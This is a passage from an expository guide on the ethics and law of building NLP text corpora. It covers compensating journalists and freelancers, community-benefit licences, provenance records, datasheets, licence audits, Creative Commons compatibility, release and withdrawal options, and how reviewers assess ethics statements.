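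Journalists may receive none of the money, because the deal pays the organisations that contributed archives and no public rule requires them to share it. The European Federation of Journalists and several national unions have asked Mediahuis to review a separate agreement, and want both employees and freelancers to be paid for AI use. Norway has gone a little further, since Kopinor signed for members of the journalists' union as well as for the publishers. But the contract lets Kopinor decide how to divide the money, so reporters cannot tell from it how much to expect.

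### Would a levy work better?

As an alternative, Keller proposes a levy, meaning a charge set by law, on the income from every commercial model trained on publicly available information. He points out that GPT-NL already has the mechanisms for one, with a common fund, payments based on use, and money that comes in only when the model earns some. It lacks a way to collect from companies that would never sign such a contract voluntarily.

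A levy could raise much more than GPT-NL's licences. If AI companies earned €1 billion a year in a country, a 1% levy would raise €10 million. GPT-NL would need €20 million in net licence revenue to pay its contributors the same amount. Keller would also spend the money more widely, on public-interest media, libraries and open projects such as encyclopedias. Few of these can negotiate a licence, and some have no copyright to sell. Dutch policymakers are considering the idea. Dutch IT Channel's *Raad voor Cultuur* reports that in June 2026 the Netherlands' Council for Culture called for a levy on AI companies.

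The main objection is that rights holders would, in exchange, give up the right to refuse training. An owner who cares mainly about money might accept this, but the Jehovah's Witnesses, who turned down Masakhane's request for reasons unrelated to price, would lose the right to refuse, which was all they wanted. Keller would still let owners sell or refuse licences when an AI system retrieves their work to answer a question, but many writers object to the training itself.

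Keller is right that a single model's revenue is too narrow a base, but his claim that licensing reaches only large, organised owners is too strong. Extended collective licensing can cover people who never negotiated, while still letting them withdraw. Unlike a levy, however, it depends on a developer being willing to pay. A university that sells nothing would owe nothing under a levy on commercial income, but the levy would not give it permission to publish articles in a corpus.

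### Licences that return value to a community

A publisher's fee does little for the speakers of a small language, who may see companies build products from their words and then sell those products to them. Okorie and Marivate, who warned of this in East Africa, helped to write a licence in response. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (2024), or NOODL, sets different terms depending on where the user is. Users in African and other developing countries can use a dataset free of charge. Users from richer countries have to agree with the dataset's owners on money or another benefit in return. A company in Boston might have to pay for a Luganda dataset that a company in Kampala gets for free.

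In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) drew on NOODL and on licences for Māori data to design the Esethu licence. Anyone can use the data for non-commercial research under a standard Creative Commons licence. Commercial users need a separate licence and pay a fee, which the owners waive for African businesses. The contract requires the owners to spend all the income on making more data in isiXhosa or, if both parties agree, another African language.

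The first dataset under this licence contains ten hours of speech. Eight isiXhosa speakers, four women and four men, recorded themselves reading articles from *Vuk'uzenzele*, a South African government newspaper. Training a speech recognition program on the recordings reduced the share of words it got wrong from 35.6% to 31.0%.

Rajab and colleagues say they paid the speakers a fair rate but do not give the amount. The speakers receive no royalties. Any licence income pays for new recordings, so a speaker benefits from it only by being hired again or by using the resulting technology. This favours the language community over the eight speakers, which seems acceptable as long as their original pay was fair and they knew the terms.

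The amount of money that licences will bring in is unknown. Rajab and colleagues project that the dataset could grow from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume that monthly licence income starts at 1% of the cost of the original dataset and grows by 20% each quarter. That income totals about 16% of the original cost over twelve months, which would pay for only 1.6 more hours at the original cost per hour. The projection must therefore depend on many licences, much cheaper recording, or some other assumption. A team should not promise speakers future work based on this projection.

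### Objections to these licences

The most obvious weakness is that the terms are hard to enforce. A company can download a research copy and train a commercial model on it, and the owners may never find out. It could also try to qualify for free use through an African partner. Under the Esethu licence, a business counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. A small team cannot easily check who owns a foreign company's shares.

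A clear fee may still attract honest buyers, because large companies have lawyers who prefer to avoid unlicensed data. Asking commercial users to apply for access also creates a record of who agreed to which terms. Enforcement works better when an institution is responsible for it. Under the Norwegian contract, the National Library must follow up reported breaches, warn the user in writing and cancel the licence if the misuse continues. A university's technology transfer office could do the same for a corpus, but a researcher on a two-year contract probably could not. A licence cannot require payment for a use that the law allows without permission, so a company relying on fair use may not have to pay.

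Unusual terms also make a dataset harder to combine with others. Under Wikipedia's licence, for example, anyone who adapts the text must allow commercial use of the result, but the Esethu research licence forbids commercial use. Keeping the two datasets in separate files usually avoids the conflict, and a dataset's owners can also grant different terms on request.

Other critics object to calling such data open, because the usual definitions of open data and open-source software do not allow a licence to favour some users over others. Norway's library accepts that the licence for its own models is not open source because it includes restrictions to protect newspapers. Rajab and colleagues reply that equal terms do not give people equal opportunities. A company with thousands of processors can do far more with a free dataset than a startup in the Eastern Cape can, so a licence that treats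 them alike mainly helps the company.

That is a good reason to charge the company, but it does not make the restricted dataset open, and the team should describe the terms accurately. The team should also consider whether anyone is likely to pay. If a language has attracted no commercial interest, a fee may drive away the only developer who would have built a spelling checker for it. The case for charging is stronger when companies are already asking for the data.

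### What a small team can do

The invented team cannot pay what Meta pays, and it has no revenue to share. It could train four small models to find out what the news and the books each add. The results would be worth reporting in its paper, but they would be a poor basis for dividing money. The team can pay properly for any new text it commissions, make a clear promise about future income, and give the publisher something useful in return for the articles.

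The promise about income can be short. For example, the licence could say that if the university sells access to the corpus or the model, the publisher and the freelancers will share 20% of the gross income, in proportion to the number of articles each supplied. Using gross income avoids arguments about which costs to deduct. On a sale of $50,000, the publisher and the freelancers would share $10,000, of which the freelancers, who own 1,100 of the 38,600 articles, would receive $285. The team needs its private list of bylines to know which freelancers to pay.

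A promise to share income from the model with the publisher is worth little if the university gives the model away under a licence that allows commercial use, because other people will then earn the money. The team can either choose a non-commercial licence, which keeps income possible, or release the model freely and tell the publisher that there will probably be no income to share.

Practical help may be worth more to a local publisher than a small cheque. Suppose a newspaper has 1,000 pages from the 1990s that exist only on paper. At six minutes a page, a research assistant earning $20 an hour could scan and check them in 100 hours, for $2,000. The newspaper would get a searchable archive to offer readers, and the team might get permission to add the text to its corpus. The Norwegian library has agreed to something similar, since its contract allows it to help publishers access their own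 content to develop their own services.

The team can also return the cleaned version of the 40,000 articles, with duplicates marked and dates corrected, or build a tool that helps reporters search them. It should ask what the newsroom needs, because researchers tend to offer what they already planned to make. A search tool needs someone to maintain it, so the agreement should set an end date for the team's support and require the team to hand over the code. Credit in the corpus's recommended citation costs nothing and may help a small publisher show funders that its archive matters. But credit doesn't pay salaries, so a team with money to spare should not offer it instead of a fee.

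The 30 freelancers may no longer write for the site, so a digitised newspaper is no use to them. They own the articles they licensed, so the team can pay them directly without the conflict of interest that made the employees' $50 a problem. At $3 an article, their 1,100 articles would cost $3,300. None of the methods produces the $3 rate, and it would not cover the time they spent writing. The team should call it a modest licence fee, offer every writer the same rate, and tell them they can ask for more or refuse.

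## Recording where the text came from and releasing the corpus

The invented team now has a licence from the news site, letters from 30 freelancers, receipts for the export work and notes on 470 books. If these are kept only in one researcher's email account, nobody else can check them, and they may disappear when that researcher changes jobs. The team needs a provenance record showing where each text came from, how the team got it and on what terms.

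### What an outsider should be able to check

Someone who opens the corpus in five years should be able to find the original of any article, see who owned it and confirm that the right person gave permission. Nine fields are enough for most texts. The right-hand column shows the entries for one of the 1,100 articles that freelancers licensed themselves.

| Field | What an outsider can check with it | Entry for one freelance article |
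|---|---|---|
| Source | Whether the original exists and matches | News site; report on a school closure, 9 March 2017; web address |
| Date obtained | Which laws and site terms applied | 12 January 2026 |
| Route | Whether the team had lawful access | Employee's export from the content management system; managing director approved keeping the file on 20 April 2026 |
| Rights holder | Whose permission the team needed | Freelance writer W-17, whose contract covered publication only |
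| Basis for use | Why the team may copy the text at all | Licence from the writer |
| Licence | The exact terms | Agreement F-17, signed 6 May 2026, no end date |
| Permission | Who agreed, and to what | W-17, for linguistic research, training a non-commercial model, and sharing with university researchers who apply; no public release |
| Payment | Who received money, and for what | $3 licence fee to W-17 on 20 May 2026; a share of any later income |
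| Changes | How the text differs from the original | Code in place of the byline; "Person A" in place of a parent's name; phone number deleted |

The team had this article for almost four months before the writer licensed it. A later date would look better but conceal the team's original mistake. The entry also needs the managing director's approval for the file and the writer's approval for the words.

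"Basis for use" and "licence" are separate fields because a team can have one without the other. For a novel from 1890, the basis is "public domain" and the licence is "none".

When the licence or owner of a text is unknown, the honest course is to record that. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) recommends stating the licence even if it is "unclear", because a blank leaves users unable to tell whether they may use the data. *Omni-JEV* (2026) describes a bilingual speech corpus built partly on internal text. Its developers report that they have not established who owns that text or whether they may publish it, and they have withheld the recordings, the full set of labels and the trained model. They also note that translating or relabelling a text does not remove the conditions attached to the original.

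Most of the record can be public, but the writer's name and signature should stay on the secure server. The university's research office could check a sample of the codes against the signed agreements. All the articles depend on 31 agreements, one with the site and 30 with freelancers, so a script can fill in the 38,600 entries by copying the terms of each agreement to the articles it covers.

The site's agreement also covers 3,500 freelance articles that the site can license to others under the writers' contracts. If the team has not seen those contracts, it should enter "publisher's assurance" rather than imply that it checked them. Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026) are careful about a similar gap in *CANDOR*. They assembled 61 speech collections, many with recordings of people whose illness or injury affects how they speak. They documented the collections' sources and licences, but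 hold participants' consent records for only a few.

### What happens without a record for each text

A team that writes a single description of its whole corpus can lose the freedom to share it, though this approach is much less work. In *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus*, Túbòsún, Aremu and colleagues (2026) released 24,905 Yorùbá sentences that volunteers had read aloud for a speech project. The project took about 11,000 of them from two news-based collections with non-commercial terms, and its own curators wrote about 12,000 more. Editors split and shortened sentences, replaced foreign names with Yorùbá ones and corrected tone marks in shared spreadsheets, without logging the changes.

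Four years later, the team tried to work out where each sentence had come from. It searched the two news collections and found only 65 exact matches and another 921 sentences that overlapped substantially. The team could no longer separate the borrowed sentences from its own, so it put the whole corpus under a non-commercial licence, although a 2024 paper had listed a licence that allowed commercial use. This was the responsible choice, but it restricted thousands of sentences that the team had written itself.

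The project did keep a list of the sentences it had given to Mozilla's Common Voice, which releases its text into the public domain. With that list, anyone can still identify those sentences and use them without restriction.

### Data statements and datasheets

A provenance record covers individual texts, so researchers also need a description of the corpus as a whole. Two widely known formats are data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, and datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues presented in *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2021.

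A data statement mainly describes whose language a corpus contains. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) summarises the format as covering why the researchers chose the texts, the language variety, the speakers and annotators, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, and the characteristics of the text. A data statement for the invented corpus would show that it overrepresents books from before 1931, but the original format has no heading for consent or payment.

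A datasheet is broader, with questions about motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Several collection questions concern consent, including whether the people described in the data knew about the collection, agreed to it, and can change their minds. Another covers who collected the data and how much they were paid. The distribution questions cover the licence and any restrictions that third parties have imposed.

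In answering these questions, the invented team would report the $720 it paid for export work but could leave out the $3 per article it paid the freelancers, because the payment question covers people who collect data, not owners who license it. The questions also don't directly cover whether the person who gave permission had the authority to do so. A team building a news corpus should add both points.

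A completed datasheet can still leave important things unclear. *The Suisse Romande Local News Dataset* (Bros and Gatica-Perez, 2025) includes one for 130,155 articles from three Swiss newspapers owned by the press group ESH Médias. The paper reports the publisher's permission in a separate section on legal matters, and the datasheet does not mention payment. The documentation also contradicts itself on two points. The paper says the researchers scraped the newspapers' websites, but the download page, *Suisse Romande Local News Dataset* (Idiap Research Institute, 2023), attributes the articles to temporary data feeds from the publisher. The paper's main text says duplicates remain in the dataset, while its datasheet says only the first copy of each article remains. Only 83,243 of the articles are unique, so removing the duplicates would shrink the dataset by more than a third.

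Because the publisher gave permission, how the text was collected matters less legally. But a researcher trying to find out why some articles are incomplete needs to know whether the feed or the scraper caused the problem. Comparing the paper, the datasheet and the download page before publication would have taken an hour or two.

### What audits of licences have found

Mahari and colleagues carried out the best-known early audit of dataset licences. With help from legal experts, they traced 1,858 datasets used to fine-tune language models (train them further for particular tasks). For each dataset, they gathered every licence they could find on hosting sites and in papers, then looked for one that its creators had applied to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code. If a dataset had several licences, they classified it by the strictest.

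An audit of dataset licences found that more than 70% of those on GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified. When Hugging Face did show a licence, 66% of the time it belonged in a different category of use from the one the dataset's creators had chosen, and it was often more permissive. The audit reduced the unspecified share to 30%, so in many cases the licence information existed but was missing from the download page.

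These figures date from 2023 and cover fine-tuning data, most of it unrelated to news archives. A newer audit suggests the problem persists. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 1,015 datasets labelled with permissive software licences, which allow almost any use if people keep the licence text and copyright notice with the data. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets, and only 2.3% had both the text and a notice. Even when a dataset had both, only about 28% of the models trained on it kept the notice.

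Jewitt and colleagues reasonably argue that a label without the licence text may not give users the rights it names. But the figure of 96.5% does not mean that nearly all these datasets are unlawful to use. An owner who chose the label would find it awkward to sue someone for relying on it. Adding a licence file would not fix the more serious risk, which is that the person who applied the label did not own the data.

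Van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, examined the licences of more than twenty families of corpora used in African language research. The audit includes a six-tier matrix of which licences are compatible, and applies the rules to data for three languages, Kituba, Zarma and Moore. It documents four kinds of failure:

- The owner prohibits the use, as with JW300.
- A collection's licence misdescribes its parts. WAXAL, a speech collection in African languages, claims a licence that requires only credit, but its own dataset card, *WaxalNLP*, also lists one that requires people to share adapted versions on the same terms.
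- A label leaves out a restriction. Tanzil, a collection of Quran translations, has a label that allows adaptation, but its terms prohibit it.
- The sources disappear. For the Congolese Radio Corpus, 402 of 405 source links no longer work.

Only the first of these depends on an owner refusing. Corpus builders could have prevented the second and third by reading the terms of each part, and reduced the damage from the fourth by keeping dated copies.

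Three pairs of students analysed the same records of 249 African language projects, compiled by the University of Pretoria's Data Science Law Lab. Ngobeni and Hailu found widespread legal risk. Delwyn Gordon and Nokhutula Madekufamba used 24 variables and rated 37% of the projects as high risk and most of the others as medium. They found that a project's funding source and commercial plans predicted how clearly it stated its licence much better than its authors' location did. Tankiso Kolobe and Andries Monyebodi used only four variables: copyright status, clarity of the licence, legal basis, and whether anyone had analysed the intellectual property. They rated 144 projects as medium risk.

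All three analyses are limited to what projects documented, so a lawful project with poor paperwork can score worse than an unlawful one with a clearly stated but false licence. The risk categories also depend on how the students chose to score the answers. Kolobe and Monyebodi trained a program that predicted the categories well, but their own scoring rule had created those categories, so the result shows that the rule is consistent, not that high-risk projects get into legal trouble. The analyses provide good evidence that documentation is poor in this field, but only weak evidence about how many projects have broken the law.

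### Licences that cannot be combined

Creative Commons licences differ in ways that matter once a team edits texts and merges them into a new work. These differences are easy to miss because the licences share a name and most of their wording.

| Licence on the original text | How the team may release an edited version |
|---|---|
| CC0 (no rights reserved) | On any terms |
| CC BY (credit) | On any terms that preserve the credit |
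| CC BY-SA (credit, share alike) | Under CC BY-SA or a licence officially listed as compatible |
| CC BY-NC (credit, non-commercial) | On non-commercial terms only |
| CC BY-NC-SA (credit, non-commercial, share alike) | Under CC BY-NC-SA only |
| CC BY-ND or CC BY-NC-ND (no derivatives) | Not at all |

Suppose a team merges sentences from a CC BY-SA encyclopedia with sentences from a CC BY-NC newspaper. The encyclopedia's licence requires the team to allow commercial use of the result, while the newspaper's licence forbids commercial use. No licence satisfies both conditions, even if the team credits every source. CC BY text can be merged with text under either licence.

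A team can normally offer CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC texts in one download if each set has its own folder and licence, because Creative Commons treats a collection of separate works differently from an adaptation. Van Gassen's conclusion that the two cannot go into one published dataset is right if the team blends them, for example by pairing sentences from each.

A no-derivatives licence is a bigger obstacle than many researchers expect, because preparing a corpus usually means changing the text. Under the current licences, a researcher can annotate a private copy. The licence prohibits redistributing tokenised (split into tokens) or annotated text, as van Gassen's abstract states in *Proceedings of Resources for African Indigenous Languages (RAIL) 2026 @ LREC 2026*, edited by Matfunjwa, Setaka and colleagues. Another version of the abstract says, less accurately, that the licence prohibits tokenisation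 and annotation altogether.

*Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a Central Kurdish speech dataset for which audiobook writers and narrators gave permission under a non-commercial, no-derivatives licence. Yet the dataset's page lists training text-to-speech programs and cloning voices among its intended uses. The dataset's creators cannot relax terms that the writers and narrators set, but they could have explained those uses when they asked for permission, or could now state which of them the licence allows.

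Even the simplest licence requires some record-keeping. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which releases edited versions of two medical datasets, lists four duties under CC BY: name the creator, include the licence with a link, state what has changed, and add no further restrictions. A team can fully meet the third duty only if it has logged its changes.

Twenty of the invented team's 70 books with valid Creative Commons labels have non-commercial licences. Suppose 10 of the rest are CC BY-SA and 40 are CC BY. The team can publish the books in three folders, sorted by licence, and let users decide which to combine. If it merged all 70 into one shuffled file, it could not lawfully publish that file under any licence.

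### Ways to release a corpus

A team has several options between making a corpus public and keeping it secret, and it can use different options for different texts.

| Form of release | What another researcher gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | A copy to keep | Nobody can control its use or recall it |
| Access on application | The full text under a signed agreement | It excludes people without an institution |
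| Search only | Matches, short extracts or article numbers | It does not allow model training |
| Derived counts | Word frequencies, labels and similar results | Nobody can check them against the text |
| Links only | Web addresses and instructions for rebuilding | Pages change or disappear |

*The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) describes CLASSLA-web 2.0, a set of corpora released in full for anyone to download. The corpora contain 17 billion words from websites in seven South Slavic languages. News is the most common type of text in all seven, and makes up more than 70% of the Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin corpora. The team acknowledges that some authors may not have consented, and publishes a notice that it will remove texts on request.

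Such a release is very useful for small languages. Linguists and teachers use the corpora, and developers have trained Slovenian language models on them. But authors can ask for their articles to be removed only if they know the corpus exists, and few people check research repositories for their own work. ArmWeb's takedown process has the same weakness. Offering removal is better than not offering it, but it does not replace asking for permission. Licences also offer limited protection, since Creative Commons acknowledges that its licences cannot prevent extractive reuse of material once it is open.

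The Suisse Romande dataset is available only to academic institutions that apply to Idiap. Someone with a permanent position must sign an agreement that limits the articles to non-commercial research, and users cannot share the articles without the publisher's consent. This gives the publisher real control, but a doctoral student needs a senior colleague to sign, and an independent developer building a spelling checker cannot apply. A team working on a small language should consider accepting applications from community organisations as well.

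*Infini-News* combines two forms of release. Researchers must state an institution and a research purpose to download the articles, while the public search service returns only pointers to matching articles, not their text. Researchers can also publish a list of the article numbers they studied so that others with access can retrieve the same articles. However, the archive's developers leave copyright compliance to each user. Users still need a licence or a legal exception, because the application requirement only controls who gets the text.

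Search can also reveal information about people, even if it only gives the number of exact matches for a phrase. For example, someone could learn something from the count for a person's name followed by "was convicted of". If a corpus contains private people's names, its distributors should block such searches or replace the names before making it searchable.

Bednarek describes ways to share newspaper corpora that researchers cannot distribute in full, including frequency lists, tables of words that occur together, and sentences in random order. Researchers can still count words in shuffled sentences, but they cannot see how a whole article works from these or from short extracts. In *Politics of Questions in News*, Bros, Barbini and colleagues (2026) studied how journalists use questions in more than 1.2 million French-language articles, some from Swiss local newspapers. They share only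 labels and metadata. Other researchers can reanalyse the labels, but need the articles to judge whether the labels are right.

The same study shows why a citation should include the version of a dataset. It credits its Swiss articles, from 2023 and 2024, to the Suisse Romande dataset, but the published description of that dataset covers articles only up to June 2022. The researchers may have used a newer version, but readers cannot retrieve the same articles from the citation.

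Publishing only links avoids copying the articles and leaves the publisher in control. If the newspaper corrects or removes a report, a corpus rebuilt from the links reflects the change. The reconstructed news graph ReGKG-2025 also points readers to articles instead of reproducing them. But links often stop working. When Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues crawled the South Slavic web again after about two years, an average of 73% of the texts in their first corpora did not appear in the second. The second crawl probably missed some pages that were still online, so the true loss may be smaller. If the invented site lost 73% of its pages over the same period, a team with only the links could recover about 10,400 of the 38,600 articles.

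### Reproducibility and the people in the text

Researchers have good reason to want complete, permanent releases, because others must be able to examine the text to discover that a surprising result came from duplicate articles or a faulty program. Journals and funders increasingly expect researchers to share their data for this reason.

To check a result, some independent researchers must be able to get the same version of the text and rerun the analysis, but the text need not be available to everyone. Access on application meets this need for most news corpora, provided that the research team, not the publisher, decides who gets access, answers requests promptly and does not turn away critics.

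A complete provenance record includes each article's web address, but anyone with the address can find the names that the team replaced. For articles with replaced names, the team should put the publication, month and article number in the public record and give the full address only to approved researchers.

Removing a few articles seldom harms reproducibility much. If a finding based on 38,600 articles changes when five of them are removed, it was probably not very reliable. The team can rerun its main analyses on each new version and report any difference. But researchers who closely study a single article may have good reasons to keep it in a secure archive.

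The hypothetical team can therefore publish word counts for the whole corpus. It can also publish its three folders of Creative Commons books and all the public-domain books except the 40 still in copyright in the EU and, for now, the three song collections. University researchers can apply for a site's news articles if its licence allows this, as W-17's does. The team can release the 15 books whose owners gave individual permission only on the terms each owner agreed to.

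### What withdrawal can achieve

Before release, the team can completely withdraw an article by deleting it, its backups and anything made from it, such as a translation or a set of labels. The provenance record makes this easier if every derived file carries the original article's number. The team then needs to keep only that number in its private removal list.

Once other people have copies, the team can ask them to delete the text but cannot make sure that they do. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of real and manipulated videos, has a sensible plan for withdrawals. Its developers plan to record everyone who receives the data, notify them when a participant withdraws, and require them under a signed agreement to delete that person's recordings. The developers will also remove fake videos made with the participant's face or voice. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024)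 also recommends registering users, and suggests checking periodically whether the original items are still available. A team that offers anonymous downloads cannot contact recipients directly, so it can only post a notice that they may not see.

Copies of a withdrawn dataset can stay in use for years. One study found 21 GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of photographs of faces, after it had been taken offline. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four by December 2022, although a web search cannot detect private use. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), three of six well-known withdrawn datasets, including MS-Celeb-1M, were removed without a stated reason. A researcher with an old copy may then assume that the download link is broken. A short notice at the original address should explain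 that the dataset is no longer fit for use and why, without identifying anyone who asked to be removed.

*SURGE* (2026), a dataset of social media posts, handles removals in batches. Its maintainers apply confirmed requests in the next version and publish a log with the number of removals. They advise researchers to cite the exact version they used so that others can reproduce their results. This is good practice, but reproducing an old result may mean keeping a version that contains withdrawn posts. A team can reduce this problem by taking old versions offline and letting approved researchers consult them only to check published findings.

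After training a model, the team can retrain it without the article, stop distributing it, or try to prevent it from reproducing the text. Mahari and colleagues call training expensive and "largely irreversible", but a small research model may be cheap enough to retrain once a year. Models that other people trained are harder to deal with because the team may not know they exist. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) notes that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have a machine-readable declaration of their training data.

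A consent form or licence therefore needs to give two cut-off dates, one for the first release and one for the start of training, and explain what the team can still do after each.

### Does naming sources invite lawsuits?

The most practical objection to this documentation is that a detailed list of sources helps people sue. Mahari and colleagues report that developers disclose less about their training data partly because of growing copyright scrutiny and the effort of crediting so many sources. The fear of lawsuits is reasonable. The rights group that forced a Dutch corpus offline could act because it knew what the corpus contained, and a small university team may be unable to afford a legal defence even if it would win.

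Openness can also put careful teams at a disadvantage, as Masakhane found when it asked about JW300. A team that publishes its sources may face complaints that a less open competitor avoids.

But if a team conceals its sources, the people whose work it used cannot refuse, correct an error, ask for payment or request removal. Concealment also passes the legal risk to other researchers, who build on the corpus without knowing what is in it. Teams with permission have the least reason to object to disclosure, since a signed licence is their best defence. The objection is strongest for teams relying on an uncertain exception, but owners also have the most reason to want to know in those cases.

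A team can have good reasons to keep some details private. A newspaper in an authoritarian country might face reprisals for working with a foreign university, and a freelancer may not want readers to know that she licensed her work for AI training. The team can give these details to an ethics board or a trusted archive and publish the rest. Fear of a lawsuit is a weaker reason for secrecy, because secrecy then protects the team and harms the people it should have asked for permission. If naming a source publicly would endanger nobody but the team is still unwilling to do it, the team should get permission or leave the text out.

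## Judging a paper's ethics statement

Reviewers have to judge whether a team had a right to use its text. They usually get the paper, a checklist the authors filled in, and an ethics statement that may be only two sentences long. They rarely see the team's provenance record.

### What authors have to answer

The best-known checklist in NLP belongs to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. Authors complete it when they submit a paper to ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for ACL conferences. The current version dates from October 2024. Six of its questions matter most for a news corpus:

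- the licence or terms for using and distributing the data (B2)
- whether the use fits the data's intended purpose and the conditions of access (B3)
- checks for information that identifies people, and steps to protect them (B4)
- how the team recruited and paid participants, and whether the pay was adequate (D2)
- whether and how people consented to the use of their data (D3)
- whether an ethics board approved the collection or ruled it exempt (D4)

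Authors who answer "yes" must point to the relevant section of the paper, and those who answer "no" must explain why. A "no" is acceptable with a good explanation, such as that they searched for a dataset's licence and couldn't find one. Under B2, authors who use text without its owners' consent should justify their legal basis for using it.

Since EMNLP 2025, readers have been able to see the answers too, because the conference publishes each accepted paper's checklist as an appendix. ACL Rolling Review warns in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. ACL advises reviewers to start their ethics assessment from the checklist, and admits it has too few people to do all the ethics reviewing it would like.

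The questions about payment and consent are poorly suited to news archives. They come under a heading about human annotators and research participants, and authors who answer "no" there can skip them. A team that got its articles from a newspaper's staff could truthfully answer "no" and never have to explain who agreed to the export or who received $50. Reviewers should therefore look for the publisher's permission under B2 and ask about payments separately.

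ACL's checklist draws on an earlier one that Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021) proposed in *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?*. Under their proposal, authors who reuse a published dataset explain why they chose it and whether their use fits its purpose and licence. Authors who create a dataset tick one of three legal bases: the data is in the public domain and licensed for research, the creators or copyright holders consented, or the paper justifies using the data without consent. If they publish the data, they need a legal basis for that as well. They also describe how they collected it, what they did to pay people fairly and how they protected personal data.

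A single tick on a checklist does not work for a corpus that mixes licensed articles with public-domain books. Rogers and colleagues want a separate checklist for each dataset in a paper, so a team with a mixed corpus can complete one for each source.

They also explain why reviewers should not simply defer to an ethics board. Boards mainly assess plans before research begins, their rules differ between countries, and some lack the expertise to judge whether a project is legal. American boards are also under pressure not to consider the long-term effects of research. A board could approve the invented team's project without anyone asking who owned the 6,000 freelance articles.

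### How often papers report an ethics review

In *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021) searched an archive of NLP papers for phrases such as "ethics committee", "review board" and "consent form". They read the 210 matching papers published up to 2019 and judged that about 94% had obtained ethics approval, although 29 of the 210 mentioned only a consent form. Fewer than 0.8% of all papers published since 2006 had sought approval, and fewer than 1.3% of those published since 2016.

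Approval was particularly rare for text that already existed. In the 58 papers Santy and colleagues examined more closely, 24 teams had sought approval for collecting data and 20 for annotating it. Only seven had sought it for scraping web pages or social media, and one for reusing an existing dataset. At ACL 2020, one of the 42 papers in the datasets and evaluation track reported approval.

These figures suggest that reviewers cannot rely on ethics boards to have examined a corpus. They do not show that 99% of NLP researchers avoided a review they needed. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) calls the low figure unsurprising because many NLP papers involve no contact with participants. A board may also decide that copying newspaper articles is outside its remit.

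No newer study seems to have repeated the count, but two from 2026 show how well authors report related matters. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from papers at EMNLP 2025. In the main track, 281 of 1,809 checklists (15.5%) contained at least one contradiction, for example when authors said they had used no data or code but also said they had documented it. The abstract gives 6%, which does not match the detailed results.

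Jinnath and Zhao also found that 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" in the main track were blank or very short (roughly ten words or fewer). They acknowledge that length is a crude test. For example, "We could not find a licence" has only six words but is close to an explanation that ACL Rolling Review gives as acceptable. The contradictions are more worrying because they suggest that many authors did not reread their answers before submitting.

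In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract information about annotation from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved over the period, but they found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain when ACL introduced its checklist in 2022. Authors described how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of annotation tasks, but often left out how much they paid them. The study did not cover permission to use text, but it suggests that adding a question to a form will not by itself produce much better answers.

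### What common phrases prove

Broscoțeanu and Ionescu (2023) collected 8,313 Romanian news articles for *A Novel Contrastive Learning Method for Clickbait Detection on RoCliCo*. They write that because the articles came from public websites, European rules allow their use in non-commercial research. They give this as their reason for releasing the corpus under a non-commercial, share-alike licence.

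Describing articles as "publicly available" establishes that anyone could read them, which helps to show lawful access, but it does not put them in the public domain. The European research exception covers copying but not publication, so a checkable statement would name the exception the team relied on to copy the articles and the permission it relied on to release them.

Other parts of the statement are clearer. The annotators were unpaid volunteers, and the team promises to remove references to anyone who asks by email. A reviewer should also raise a small inconsistency: the paper names six news sites, but its ethics statement gives the number as five.

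Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, gathered 3.7 million articles from 11 American news outlets for a model that detects political leanings. They state that they did so "in a manner consistent with the terms of use of the original sources". But they took the pages from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, which have their own terms, and the articles date from 2000 to 2021. Up to 13 organisations' terms could therefore matter, some in several versions. Without a list of the terms and the dates on which the team read them, the statement shows only that the team believed it had complied.

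The same team consulted the American statute and "ensured" that its collecting was fair use. Nobody can ensure this in advance, because a court may weigh the factors differently. "We believe this is fair use", followed by reasons, would be more accurate and let readers disagree with the reasons. The claim also covers only the collecting, but the team offers the dataset on request, and giving copies to others may affect the publishers' market differently.

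The team adds that everyone involved had completed training in human-subjects research, but that is different from having a board review the project.

Katz and colleagues thank the Yiddish studies journal *In geveb* for "granting permission" to include expert translations in a set of translation tests. Naming the organisation, the material and the use makes the statement much easier to check. The permission covers 4,292 of the 5,287 sentence pairs in the tests. The other 995 come from the Yiddish edition of the *Forward*, a newspaper that the acknowledgement does not mention. A reviewer could also ask whether the journal's translators had given it the right to license their work.

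### The Yiddish corpus in full

Katz and colleagues built their corpus to train MameLoshnLM, a Yiddish language model. They list every source with its size and a basis for using it, so an outsider can redo the calculation.

| Source | Text tokens (millions) | Share | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yiddish Book Center's digital library | 4,230.0 | 80.0% | Research agreement |
| Two discussion forums | 951.7 | 18.0% | Fair use and similar exceptions |
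| The *Forward* | 49.4 | 0.9% | Fair-use provision in its terms |
| Hamaspik and yiddish.news | 27.4 | 0.5% | Fair use and similar exceptions |
| Wikipedia | 16.9 | 0.3% | Open licence |
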